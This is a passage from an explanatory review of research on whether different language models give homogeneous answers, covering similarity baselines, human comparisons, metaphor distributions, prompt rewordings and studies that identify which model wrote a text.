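The third kind of evidence doesn't depend on a cutoff score for similarity. For each prompt, the researchers found the 50 answers out of 1,250 that were most similar to each other, and counted how many models had written them. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. They came from about eight models on average, and from more than ten for some prompts. If the 25 models had been interchangeable, the number would have been about 22. Eight is a lot of overlap, but most models were still missing from the tightest group of answers.

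### Shared phrases and a shared metaphor

The fourth kind of evidence is that different models sometimes used the same words, which can be seen without embeddings. One prompt asked for two or three sentences about a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". The prompt included the word "bold", but nothing in it suggested "elevate" or "eye-catching".

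Another prompt asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help. Two Qwen models both wrote, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." This is weaker evidence of agreement between models than the iPhone phrases, which came from two different companies' models. Alibaba made both Qwen models, and the last three parts of the motto follow the three topics in the prompt. Examples like these show that verbatim overlap occurs, but they don't show how often.

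Jiang and colleagues argue that the models also share ideas when their wording differs. Their main example is a request for a metaphor about time, which 25 models answered a total of 1,250 times. They reduced the embeddings of these answers to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and plotted the results. They describe the answers as forming two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The plot became the best-known illustration of the view, though Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that the answers form two clusters.

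### Models compared with people

High similarity between models would matter less if people's answers to the same prompts were just as similar. *Artificial Hivemind* compares models only with one another, but Wenger and Kenett (2025) had compared models with people nine months earlier in *We're Different, We're the Same*.

Wenger and Kenett used three standard tests of creativity. In the Alternative Uses Task, the participant lists creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork or a pair of pants. In Forward Flow, the participant starts from a word such as "snow" and keeps adding the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 words. In the Divergent Association Task, the participant lists ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. They chose tests with very short answers because they wanted to compare ideas, and stories by different models might look alike merely because the models share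 habits of style.

They gave the tests to 22 models and 102 people recruited online, not counting 12 participants they excluded as likely bots or inattentive. For the main comparison they used only seven of the models, each from a different developer, so that closely related models couldn't inflate the similarity. They joined each participant's answers to a prompt into one text, removed punctuation and very common words, and computed its embedding. They reported cosine distances between these embeddings, so a higher number means more variety.

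| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Alternative Uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 | 1.1 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's on every test. Individually, the models' answers scored slightly higher than people's for originality on two of the tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow, so dull answers don't explain the similarity. A single answer from a model can therefore seem original to a user who doesn't see that other models give similar ones.

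The p-values, some as low as 10⁻⁸⁰, exaggerate how certain the result is, because the pairs of models aren't independent observations. Seven models make only 21 pairs for each prompt, and every model appears in six of them. But the gaps are large and are all in the same direction.

Wenger and Kenett tried to rule out the form of the answers as an explanation for the models' similarity. With their first prompt for the Alternative Uses Task, models gave longer answers than people did, and longer texts might look more alike. They reworded the prompt until the lengths roughly matched, which hardly changed the result. When they compared only the one-word answers, the models were still more alike than people, but the gap shrank by about half, from 0.279 to 0.142. They call the effect of structure small, which fits the rewording result better than the one-word comparison. The other two creativity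 tests are stronger evidence on this point because everyone gives single words in them.

Online participants might also have used a chatbot, which would make people's answers look more alike and the gap look smaller. Wenger and Kenett checked for this by comparing their participants with people who took the same tests in person before chatbots were common. The earlier group varied somewhat more on the Alternative Uses Task and somewhat less on the other two tests, so the online sample doesn't seem to have been unusual.

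Another result supports the view that switching to a different developer's model makes little difference. On the Alternative Uses Task, five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441 from each other, compared with 0.445 for models from different developers, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A family's fingerprint may be obvious in several paragraphs of prose but barely affect which uses for a fork its models suggest.

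When the system prompt told the models to be as original and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score, the average distance rose from 0.459 to 0.576. This closed about two-fifths of the gap between models and people, although Wenger and Kenett describe the improvement as slight. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also increased the distance, to 0.492, so any unusual instruction may produce part of the gain.

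*Large language models are homogeneously creative*, published in March 2026, is a later version of the study. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that the researchers also tried raising the temperature. The answers became more varied, but they soon turned into gibberish that no longer followed the task instructions.

*IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to push models beyond their most obvious ideas. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas from different models remained similar, and most involved digital technology.

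### Why training might favour one answer

Neither study identifies the cause. In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger suggests that commercial models are alike because they learn from the same data, essentially the whole internet. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and training on other models' outputs as possible reasons. They also investigate whether post-training contributes by rewarding models for a narrow idea of quality.

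Many developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people like a river metaphor and a thief metaphor equally well on average, but the reward model consistently scores the river higher, the assistant will learn to use the river metaphor. If several companies' reward models favour the river, their assistants could all end up using it.

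Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 ratings from 2,296 people to test how well automatic scores match people's judgements. In 18,750 of the ratings, people scored a single answer for quality from 1 to 5, covering 15 answers to each of 50 prompts. The other 12,500 compare two answers to the same prompt, with ten pairs for each prompt. Twenty-five people rated each answer and each pair, and they often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Training datasets usually have only a few ratings per item, too few to distinguish an answer that everyone finds decent from one that some people love and others dislike.

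The researchers compared the average human rating of each answer with three kinds of automatic score. The first, from 56 language models, measured how predictable the answer was. The second came from six reward models, and the third from four "judges", which are language models instructed to grade answers. The researchers then repeated the comparison on answers of similar quality, meaning those with close average human ratings. The table gives the correlations for one of their methods for choosing these answers. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement with the human ratings.

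| Answers included | Predictability | Reward models | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 answers | 0.361 | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| The 60% closest in quality, chosen within each prompt | 0.412 | 0.312 | 0.248 |
| The 60% closest in quality, chosen across all prompts | 0.242 | 0.178 | 0.138 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores correlate less with human ratings when answers are similarly good. They also found lower correlations on answers the raters disagreed about. They consider this important because open-ended prompts often have many similarly good answers, and a reward model that doesn't score them similarly will train the assistant to favour one of them for no good reason.

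The mechanism is plausible, but these correlations are weak evidence for it. Correlations nearly always fall when the items being compared are almost equal, because the remaining differences are largely chance, such as which 25 people happened to rate each answer. Even an excellent reward model would do worse on such a set. The correlation for reward models also hardly fell when the similar answers were selected within each prompt. That comparison matters most because training rewards one answer over another to the same prompt. The result for divisive answers depends on how disagreement is measured, too. Among the 60 most divisive answers, the correlation for reward models was 0.175 by one measure and 0.322 by another, and the second is almost the same as for the full set. A more direct test would measure how far apart the reward scores are for answers that people rate equally.

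### Why the similarity worries researchers

Wenger and Kenett cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people who wrote stories with help from GPT-4 produced more creative stories than people who wrote alone, but their stories resembled each other more. If different models give nearly the same answers, having writers use different chatbots would help much less than people expect, because the loss of variety would come from using language models at all rather than from everyone using the same one.

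Brainstorming makes up 15.2% of the queries in Infinity-Chat, so many people already ask chatbots for ideas. Jiang and colleagues fear that seeing the same suggestions repeatedly will gradually make people's own thinking more uniform. They also regard "time is a river" as a Western metaphor, and suggest that models which always choose it may crowd out other traditions. Their prompts were all in English, so they couldn't test whether models give such similar answers in other languages, but they expect so because the training data overlap worldwide.

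There is some evidence that language models are making people's writing styles more similar while largely preserving the meaning. Sourati and colleagues reported this in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 after analysing more than 880,000 texts, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

The last worry is about distillation. Training a new model on the outputs of a single source model can make it repetitive, so some developers combine the outputs of several. Jiang and colleagues warn that this adds little variety if the source models already give similar answers. Each generation of models would then learn the same narrow range of answers from the one before.

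## The view that homogeneity has not yet been measured

A similarity score means little unless we know what score to expect from models that haven't converged. Two cooks who have never influenced each other will still write similar pancake recipes, because both will use flour, eggs and milk. Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University made this kind of objection to *Artificial Hivemind* in September 2026. They argue that the published evidence can't establish whether language models have converged, mainly because it lacks a suitable baseline, but they don't claim that the models are diverse.

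They had good material for testing this, because Jiang and colleagues gave them the answers of 43 models from the original study, all with downloadable weights. They also collected new answers from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most of these, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are newer than the models in the original study.

They dispute what high similarity scores mean, not the measurements themselves. When they asked the 15 models for metaphors, pairs of answers from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original finding that such averages are usually above 0.8.

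### How similar different ideas are

The original study compares its similarity scores with only one baseline, the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this baseline again on the 43 models and found a median of about 0.11. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion called The Next Exodus Society and a 100-word answer about what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. The two share no topic, vocabulary or format. Two sensible answers to the same prompt will be far more similar than that, whoever writes them, so a score above 0.11 shows little more than that the models answered the question.

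A stricter baseline is the similarity between answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt. If one answer compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief, the models haven't converged on a metaphor, but both answers are short, figurative and about time. The similarity of such pairs shows how much of a high score comes from answering the same prompt.

Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the answers to each prompt into groups by idea, paired answers from different groups, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair with the same embedding model as the original study. For 50 prompts, they used clustering algorithms to group answers whose embeddings were close together. For 15 prompts, they had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers per prompt and assign each answer to one core idea. The second method is a useful check because it sorts answers without embeddings, whereas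 the first uses the same embeddings to sort the answers and to compare them.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Pairs above 0.7 | Pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | almost none | almost none |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by clustering) | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by Claude) | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |

A score of 0.8 is only about 0.1 above the typical score for two different ideas, and between a fifth and a third of such pairs exceed 0.8. The score looks extraordinary when the baseline is unrelated prompts.

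The baseline depends partly on how finely the answers are sorted. If an algorithm splits one idea into two groups, it counts some pairs of answers with the same idea as different, which raises the baseline. The effect seems small here. For most prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues had to set the number of groups themselves, and changing it from three to eight raised the median only from 0.715 to 0.728.

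The baseline also varies greatly between prompts. With the clustering method, the typical similarity of different ideas was 0.26 for one prompt and 0.90 for another, and it was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50 prompts. No single cutoff can work for all 50, because a score of 0.8 would be strong evidence of agreement on the first prompt but no evidence on the second.

Even among answers to the same prompt, similarity only moderately predicts whether two answers share an idea. A pair that Claude had sorted under the same idea scored higher than a pair it hadn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

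### What remains above the baseline

The new baseline doesn't explain all of the similarity. Jiang and colleagues reported that, with min-p sampling, a decoding method designed for variety, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8. The share for pairs of different ideas was 32% when the ideas were sorted by clustering and 20% when they were sorted by Claude. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence in the original data is real but smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

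These ratios are uncertain because the 61.2% may not be a share of response pairs. Jiang and colleagues describe it as one, but the caption of the chart it comes from describes average similarities for each prompt. If the figure is a share of averages, it isn't comparable with a share of individual pairs, because averages vary less.

The 61.2% also comes from answers by the same model, while the baseline comes from a pool of 43 models. The ratios therefore measure how much a model repeats itself rather than how similar different models are, which is Jiang and colleagues' main worry.

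Answers with different ideas typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, which gives a baseline for comparing different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 0.71, were within that range, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max, at 0.82, were clearly above it. The baseline and the model scores cover different models and prompts, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

The baseline could also be too high. It comes entirely from text by language models, so a style that all models share would make even their different ideas look alike, and the baseline would hide some of the convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for signs of this in answers to unrelated prompts. The median similarity was 0.111 for pairs from the same model and 0.109 for pairs from different models, so a model's own style adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ. Style could still have an effect when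 the topic is the same, and so could habits that all the models share, but these possibilities can only be tested with answers from people.

In another respect, the baseline is too low. People who write independently sometimes have the same idea, but the baseline includes only different ideas, so it sets a stricter standard than people would meet. The two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

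### How much eight models out of 25 means

The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight of the 25 models on average, and that number needs a reference point too. Jiang and colleagues explained that it would be 1 if the models' answers were completely separate, but they gave no figure for the opposite extreme.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that figure. If the models are so alike that the text of an answer doesn't depend on which model wrote it, the 50 answers are like a random draw from the pool. A given model wrote 50 of the 1,250 answers, so the first draw misses it with probability 1,200/1,250, or 0.96. The second misses it with probability 1,199/1,249, and so on. Multiplying all 50 fractions gives a probability of about 0.125 that the model doesn't appear at all. Each model therefore appears with probability 0.875, and the expected number of models is 25 × 0.875,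 or about 21.9.

They describe 21.9 as a rough guide, since the 50 most similar answers aren't a random draw. But the upper end of the scale is sound, because if the models were interchangeable, their names would be attached to the answers at random, and any 50 answers selected for their text alone would contain about 21.9 models on average.

The observed count of eight is about a third of the way from complete separation to full mixing, but it's hard to say whether that is a lot. If 25 people each wrote 50 metaphors about time, several would mention rivers, and the 50 most similar metaphors would come from more than one person. The useful comparison would be the count for 25 writers known to be diverse, but neither group of researchers has it.

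### One dominant metaphor, not two

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the claim that the models' metaphors for time form two clusters, a river and a weaver. The original plot used two dimensions, which they found capture only 18% to 19% of the variation among the 43 models' metaphors. Answers that look close together in a two-dimensional plot can be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out.

They then repeated the experiment with their 15 models. They asked for metaphors about time and 11 other topics chosen in advance, such as love, food and the Internet, and collected 50 answers from each model on each topic. The two-dimensional plots showed more than two groups for every topic, and roughly six for time.

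Three clustering algorithms, applied to more of each embedding than the plot shows, also found more than two clusters for every topic. The number depended heavily on the algorithm, with 42, 5 and 4 clusters for the original time metaphors. When Schaeffer and colleagues used only 15 of the 43 original models at a time, to match the size of their own collection, two of the algorithms found three clusters or fewer. Counting clusters of embeddings is therefore a poor way to count ideas, and this part of the reanalysis is weaker evidence than the part that uses the text itself.

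For that part, Claude Fable 5 read every time metaphor in both collections and recorded what time was compared to, which could be several things in one answer. As a check, another copy of the model labelled 100 random answers from each collection without seeing the existing labels. Its main label matched one of the existing labels for all 100 new answers and for 96 of the original answers. Two copies of one model could make the same mistakes, but it is easy to verify whether an answer mentions a river.

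| What the answer compares time to | 15 mostly newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Both collections have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The weaver doesn't form a second cluster in either, and it isn't even the second most common metaphor.

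Schaeffer and colleagues summarise such results with the effective number of ideas, which depends on how common each idea is:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of idea i, and the sum in brackets, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Four equally common ideas have an effective number of 4. If two ideas have shares of 90% and 10%, the entropy is about 0.33 and the effective number is about 1.4, because the rarer idea adds little variety.

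The effective number of 6.23 for the new time metaphors may overstate their diversity, because it counts every comparison in every answer, and 132 of the 750 answers offered a list of metaphors instead of one. Only five of the 15 models gave lists. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 86% of the time, while the OpenAI models never did. Of the 37 things that the answers compared time to, 26 appeared only in lists. For example, all 31 answers that mentioned a train offered another comparison first.

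Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors fell to 1.86, below the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give. The original description was therefore wrong about the number of clusters, but it didn't exaggerate how concentrated the answers were.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated. They argue that the shape of the distribution still matters, because rare alternatives show that models can produce other metaphors without new training, and a better prompt might elicit them. But most of the alternatives come from the few models that give lists, and they didn't test whether every model produces alternatives of its own.

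The labels also show agreement that the similarity scores miss. The averages that Schaeffer and colleagues report imply a mean similarity of about 0.69 between time metaphors from different models in the new collection. That is slightly below the typical similarity of different ideas in the original data, even though four in five of the new answers contain a river. A short sentence about a river and a list of five metaphors that includes a river may not have very similar embeddings. Similarity scores can therefore overstate homogeneity when a baseline is missing and understate it when answers differ in form.

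Time was also an unusually favourable topic for the view that models have converged. Of the 12 topics, it had the highest average similarity within a model, at 0.854, compared with 0.741 for food. Claude also sorted 100 answers on each topic by core idea, in two separate samples. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature. A reader who sees only the river example would overestimate how much models agree on metaphors in general.

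### What happens when the prompt asks for originality

Jiang and colleagues found that min-p sampling left most of the similarity in place, and wrote that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is not evidence about other methods that leave the model unchanged. They also do not accept that min-p increases variety. In an earlier reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers, Schaeffer and others found no advantage in diversity over ordinary sampling.

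A simple alternative is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote five new versions of the request for a metaphor and gave them to the same 15 models on the same 12 topics. One added the word "creative", another asked for something original and memorable without clichés, and a third asked for inspiration from an unexpected field. The fourth told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the last asked it to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then do something different.

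All five made the answers more varied overall. The poet prompt had the largest effect, increasing the average cosine distance between answers from 0.341 to 0.443 across all the models. The participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in, rose from 13.8 to 44.8. This ratio is 1 if all the variation is along one direction and 10 if ten directions contribute equally. Longer answers can't explain these increases, because answers to the poet prompt were about 26% shorter than the originals.

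The rewordings did much less to separate the models from each other. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged each model's embeddings and compared the directions of the 15 averages. The average distance between them rose by 4% when the prompt asked for an unexpected field, and fell by 3% to 12% for the other four rewordings. Two other measures rose modestly. A better prompt clearly makes each model less repetitive, but these results are weak evidence that it makes different models less alike.

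More varied embeddings could also come from more varied wording, so Claude Fable 5 sorted some of the answers by idea. Among the answers that Claude could place in a group, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% with the original prompt to 34% with the poet prompt and 35% with the prompt to avoid the usual metaphor. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 and 3.97 respectively, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

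This last result is weak evidence that the rewordings produced no new ideas, because the method could hardly detect rare ones. An idea counted only if at least 10 of the 100 sampled answers expressed it, so the count could never exceed 10. The share of answers that fitted no group rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these may have been original metaphors that appeared only once or twice, and others may have been too vague or muddled to classify.

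The experiment shows that prompts can reduce the measured repetition, which fits Wenger and Kenett's result with a similar prompt. It doesn't show that the answers were good, since Schaeffer and colleagues didn't assess quality. It also doesn't show that changes to training are unnecessary, because most people who ask for a metaphor won't ask for a startling one. As the researchers point out, though, a chatbot's developer could add such instructions without users seeing them.

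### The revised wording of *Artificial Hivemind*

Jiang and colleagues are more cautious on all three disputed points in a revised version of their paper, published on 6 October 2026.

Schaeffer and colleagues quote an earlier version, in which the time metaphors "form just two primary clusters". The revised version refers to "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", which describes how the plot looks without claiming how many ideas the answers contain. The earlier version presented the similarity of unrelated answers as a baseline, but the revised version calls it "not a matched baseline". The revised version also describes training as "another crucial component" of a solution, which leaves room for prompts and sampling methods.

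The revision isn't entirely consistent, because the limitations section still describes a "river/weaver" dichotomy as a clear pattern. The revision keeps the measurements and the paper's main claim that different models give strikingly similar answers.

### The missing comparison with people

The fear behind *Artificial Hivemind* is that models will replace a wide range of human ideas with a narrow one. Testing this requires knowing how wide the human range is. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, going back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. If 85% of people would also choose it when asked for one metaphor, the models are only reproducing a human habit, but if 20% would, the models have narrowed the range considerably. The reanalysis also has no human answers for comparison.

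Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses in a small pilot with three prompts and paid online participants. They didn't use the submissions because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. Anyone who builds a human baseline now has to check that people wrote the responses.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (October 2026) needed no new participants because it used an existing dataset with about three human answers to each prompt. It covers 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, and each of 23 models with downloadable weights answered every prompt 50 times. For each prompt, the study averages the similarity over all pairs of a model's answers, does the same for the human answers, and then compares the two averages across prompts. This addresses the objection about baselines, because people and models answer the same prompts. Three human answers make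 only three pairs, so the human figure for any one prompt is very uncertain, but the errors should largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts.

Wenger and Kenett had already compared models with people on short creativity tests and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. So the claim that nobody has measured convergence properly is too broad if it covers the whole field. It applies much better to *Artificial Hivemind*, which uses longer answers to the kinds of request people really send to chatbots.

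Results for longer texts are similar to those of the creativity tests. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories people wrote for r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post ideas for others to turn into fiction. It measured how similar the narratives were using human judgements and three automatic methods. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the people's. Leading models in particular tended towards a generic story that resembled individual human stories but did not capture their variety as a group.

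Forum writers may be more varied than most people, since they choose which prompts to answer and can read earlier replies before they start. Even so, the human stories provide a baseline for how similar texts on the same subject ordinarily are, which makes the finding hard to dismiss as ordinary similarity. Hatzel also found that telling models what to avoid, or changing the temperature, made no meaningful difference to how similar the stories were. This result is less hopeful than the one from the metaphor prompts. It is based on judgements about the stories' plots, whereas most of the gains for metaphors were in the variety of embeddings.

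## How much of a fingerprint survives rewriting, and between closely related models

Some habits that identify a model are trivial, such as opening with "Certainly!" or putting key points in bold. A fingerprint of only such habits would be no evidence against convergence. But if models also differ in the points they make and the examples they choose, the claim that they give nearly the same answers needs qualifying. Researchers have tested this by rewriting answers to change the wording but keep the meaning, then checking whether a classifier can still identify the model.

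### Answers rewritten by another model

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each answer in their collection, translate it into Chinese, and summarise it in one paragraph. Because the same model did all the rewriting, any consistent difference that remained must have come from the originals. They then trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text.

| Rewriting | Five chat models | Four small assistants | Four base models |
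|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| (Random guessing) | 20% | 25% | 25% |

The classifier was right about 97% of the time on the chat models' original texts, so paraphrase and translation lowered its accuracy by only about six percentage points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the meaning of an answer does more to identify its source than its exact wording. The translation result supports this conclusion, since translation left hardly any of the English words.

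Rewriting doesn't remove all traces of form. A paraphrase can keep the original's length, lists and order of points, and a translator may turn a model's favourite phrase into the same Chinese phrase every time. A one-paragraph summary removes most of these clues, and accuracy on the chat models was still almost three times chance, which is better evidence that the models differ in content. The size of the drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a summary leaves out content as well as form.

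These classifiers were also trained on rewritten texts. Their accuracy shows that rewriting left enough information to identify the models, but a classifier trained on ordinary answers might not recognise the rewritten ones.

### Why an older study found the opposite

In an earlier experiment, paraphrasing made attribution much less accurate. Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023), in *A Ship of Theseus*, trained classifiers on original texts by seven candidate authors, with human writers counted as one author and six language models of the time as the others. After ChatGPT paraphrased the test texts once, the best classifier's F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.33. Two more rounds of paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.29.

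Most of the errors arose because ChatGPT was one of the seven candidates and the classifier usually attributed the paraphrased texts to it. When Tripto and colleagues counted ChatGPT as the correct author of its paraphrases, the first round of paraphrasing reduced the score by only 6.9%, compared with 57.1% when they counted the original author. They also found that paraphrasing changed a text's style much more than its content.

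The classifiers in the two experiments were trained differently, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tried both kinds of training on the same texts about financial risk, written by seven models. Classifiers that used counts of short character sequences identified the source of 51.0% of the paraphrased texts when trained only on originals, and 99.8% when their training included paraphrases. They did equally well when their training included other kinds of rewriting but no paraphrases.

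So the paraphrases still differed from model to model, but a classifier trained only on the originals relied on the wrong clues. The 99.8% probably overstates how well this would work elsewhere, because all the texts covered one narrow subject and came from prompts with a shared structure. Armstrong also warns that success on four known kinds of rewriting is little evidence of success on a new kind.

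### Removing one kind of clue at a time

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) removed clues in stages to find out which ones matter. They used one model from each of eight families: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Each model answered the same 799 prompts. About half came from Infinity-Chat, the collection behind *Artificial Hivemind*, and the rest came from a general set of requests and a set the researchers designed to cover five kinds of task.

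They described each answer with four groups of features. The first covers layout and length, including the number of words, headings, bullet points and commas. The second covers style, including the variety of the vocabulary, the share of function words such as "the" and "of", and common sequences of parts of speech. The third covers wording, using TF-IDF weights for words, two-word phrases and short sequences of characters. The fourth is an embedding of the whole answer, from the same OpenAI model that Jiang and colleagues used.

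A logistic regression then assigned each answer to one of the eight models, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The researchers kept all the answers to a prompt in the same set, training or test, so the classifier couldn't benefit from training on other answers to the test prompts.

The researchers weakened the clues in two ways. In one, they stripped the text in stages. They cut words from both ends of each answer (15 from each end if the answer was longer than 50 words), then removed headings, lists and other formatting, and finally removed capitals, punctuation and emojis. In the other, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the whole answer while keeping every fact, example and qualification. In the harshest test, they paraphrased the answer and then removed its formatting, punctuation and outer words.

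| Version of the text | Layout and length | Style | Words | Embedding | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Beginning and end cut | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
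| Paraphrased, then stripped | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

The researchers recomputed the features for every version and, judging by the setup, trained a separate classifier for each. The accuracies therefore measure how much information about which model wrote the text is left, as in the test by Sun and colleagues. They are lower than in that test partly because this task was harder, with eight candidate models instead of five and about 640 training answers per model instead of 10,000.

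Paraphrasing barely affected the layout features, which fell from 52.4% to 48.1%. This was expected, because the paraphraser had instructions to keep the paragraphs, lists and approximate word count. The 71.9% after paraphrasing therefore reflects a good deal of form that the paraphraser didn't change. The 55.9% after paraphrasing and stripping is a better estimate of what remains when both wording and layout have changed.

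Paraphrasing alone lowered the accuracy with all four groups by 9.5 percentage points, and stripping alone lowered it by 14.4. If paraphrasing and stripping removed entirely different clues, doing both would lower it by about 24 points. The actual drop was 25.5, so there was little overlap between the habits that stripping removed and the wording that paraphrasing changed.

The embedding must record some formatting and punctuation along with meaning, as Modarres and colleagues acknowledge. Its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 50.9% when the researchers stripped the text, although nearly all the words remained in the same order.

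### Subtracting what the prompt contributes

Most of what an embedding records about an answer is its subject. Eight answers about hardwood floors have similar embeddings because they are all about hardwood floors, and this makes the differences between models harder to find. Modarres and colleagues removed the shared part with what they call a prompt-neutralised embedding. For each prompt, they averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers and subtracted the average from each one:

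neutralised embedding = embedding of the answer − average embedding of the eight answers to that prompt

A simplified example with two models and a single number from the embedding shows why this helps. Suppose the number is 3 for model A's answer about floors and 7 for its answer about taxes, while model B's numbers are 1 and 5. Model A always scores 2 higher than model B on the same prompt, but no single cutoff separates A's answers from B's. The average is 2 for floors and 6 for taxes. Subtracting these averages gives +1 for both of A's answers and −1 for both of B's, so a cutoff at 0 identifies which model wrote each answer.

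The subtraction raised the embedding's accuracy from 66.0% to 83.8% on the original texts. On texts that the researchers had paraphrased and stripped, it raised accuracy from 41.9% to 59.4%, higher than all four groups of ordinary features combined. The models' answers differed in consistent ways that the subject of the prompt had mostly hidden.

The method is useful for showing that the differences exist, but it can't identify what wrote a text found on its own, because it needs answers from all the candidates to the same prompt. It also gives the classifier information that the ordinary embedding lacks, so the two accuracies aren't directly comparable.

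### Models from the same family

Models from one family are much harder to tell apart than models from different developers. Modarres and colleagues tried to tell four Llama models apart, two at a time. With all four groups of features, accuracy ranged from 61.4% to 72.1%, where guessing would give 50%. After paraphrasing and stripping, accuracy fell to between 55% and 60%, so little of the difference remained.

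Size made less difference than release. The hardest pair to tell apart was the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, at 61.4%. Two 70-billion-parameter models from different releases, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, were somewhat easier, at 66.4%. In other families, results ranged from 62.3% for two sizes of Qwen3 to 94.4% for two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters.

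In the earlier test of four Qwen2.5 sizes by Sun and colleagues, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but some sizes were much easier to tell apart than others. When it had only two sizes to choose between, accuracy ranged from 63.1% for the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models to 85.5% for the 14-billion and 72-billion ones. A classifier could tell the base version of the 7-billion-parameter model from its assistant version 96.8% of the time, so post-training changed this model's writing more than any difference in size did.

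A classifier that can't identify the exact model may still identify its family. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 texts from 16 models in the DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS (OpenAI's downloadable models) families. A logistic regression on embeddings of the texts identified the right family for 80.4% of the test texts, but the right model for only 49.6%. Most of the errors were between closely related models.

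The gap is smaller than it looks, because naming a family is easier. Seven of the 16 models were Qwen models, so a classifier that always output "Qwen" would have been right about 44% of the time. Random guessing among the 16 models would be right only 6.25% of the time, so 49.6% is a good result.

The limit also depends on what the models write. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) tested whether 51 models from 17 families could be identified by their answers to a prompt for a sequence of integers. One answer identified the right family 97.6% of the time. With five answers, accuracy was 100% for the family and 97.4% for the exact model. This shows that models from one family can behave differently even when their prose is hard to tell apart, though answers to a special prompt aren't fingerprints in the usual sense, which appear in ordinary output.

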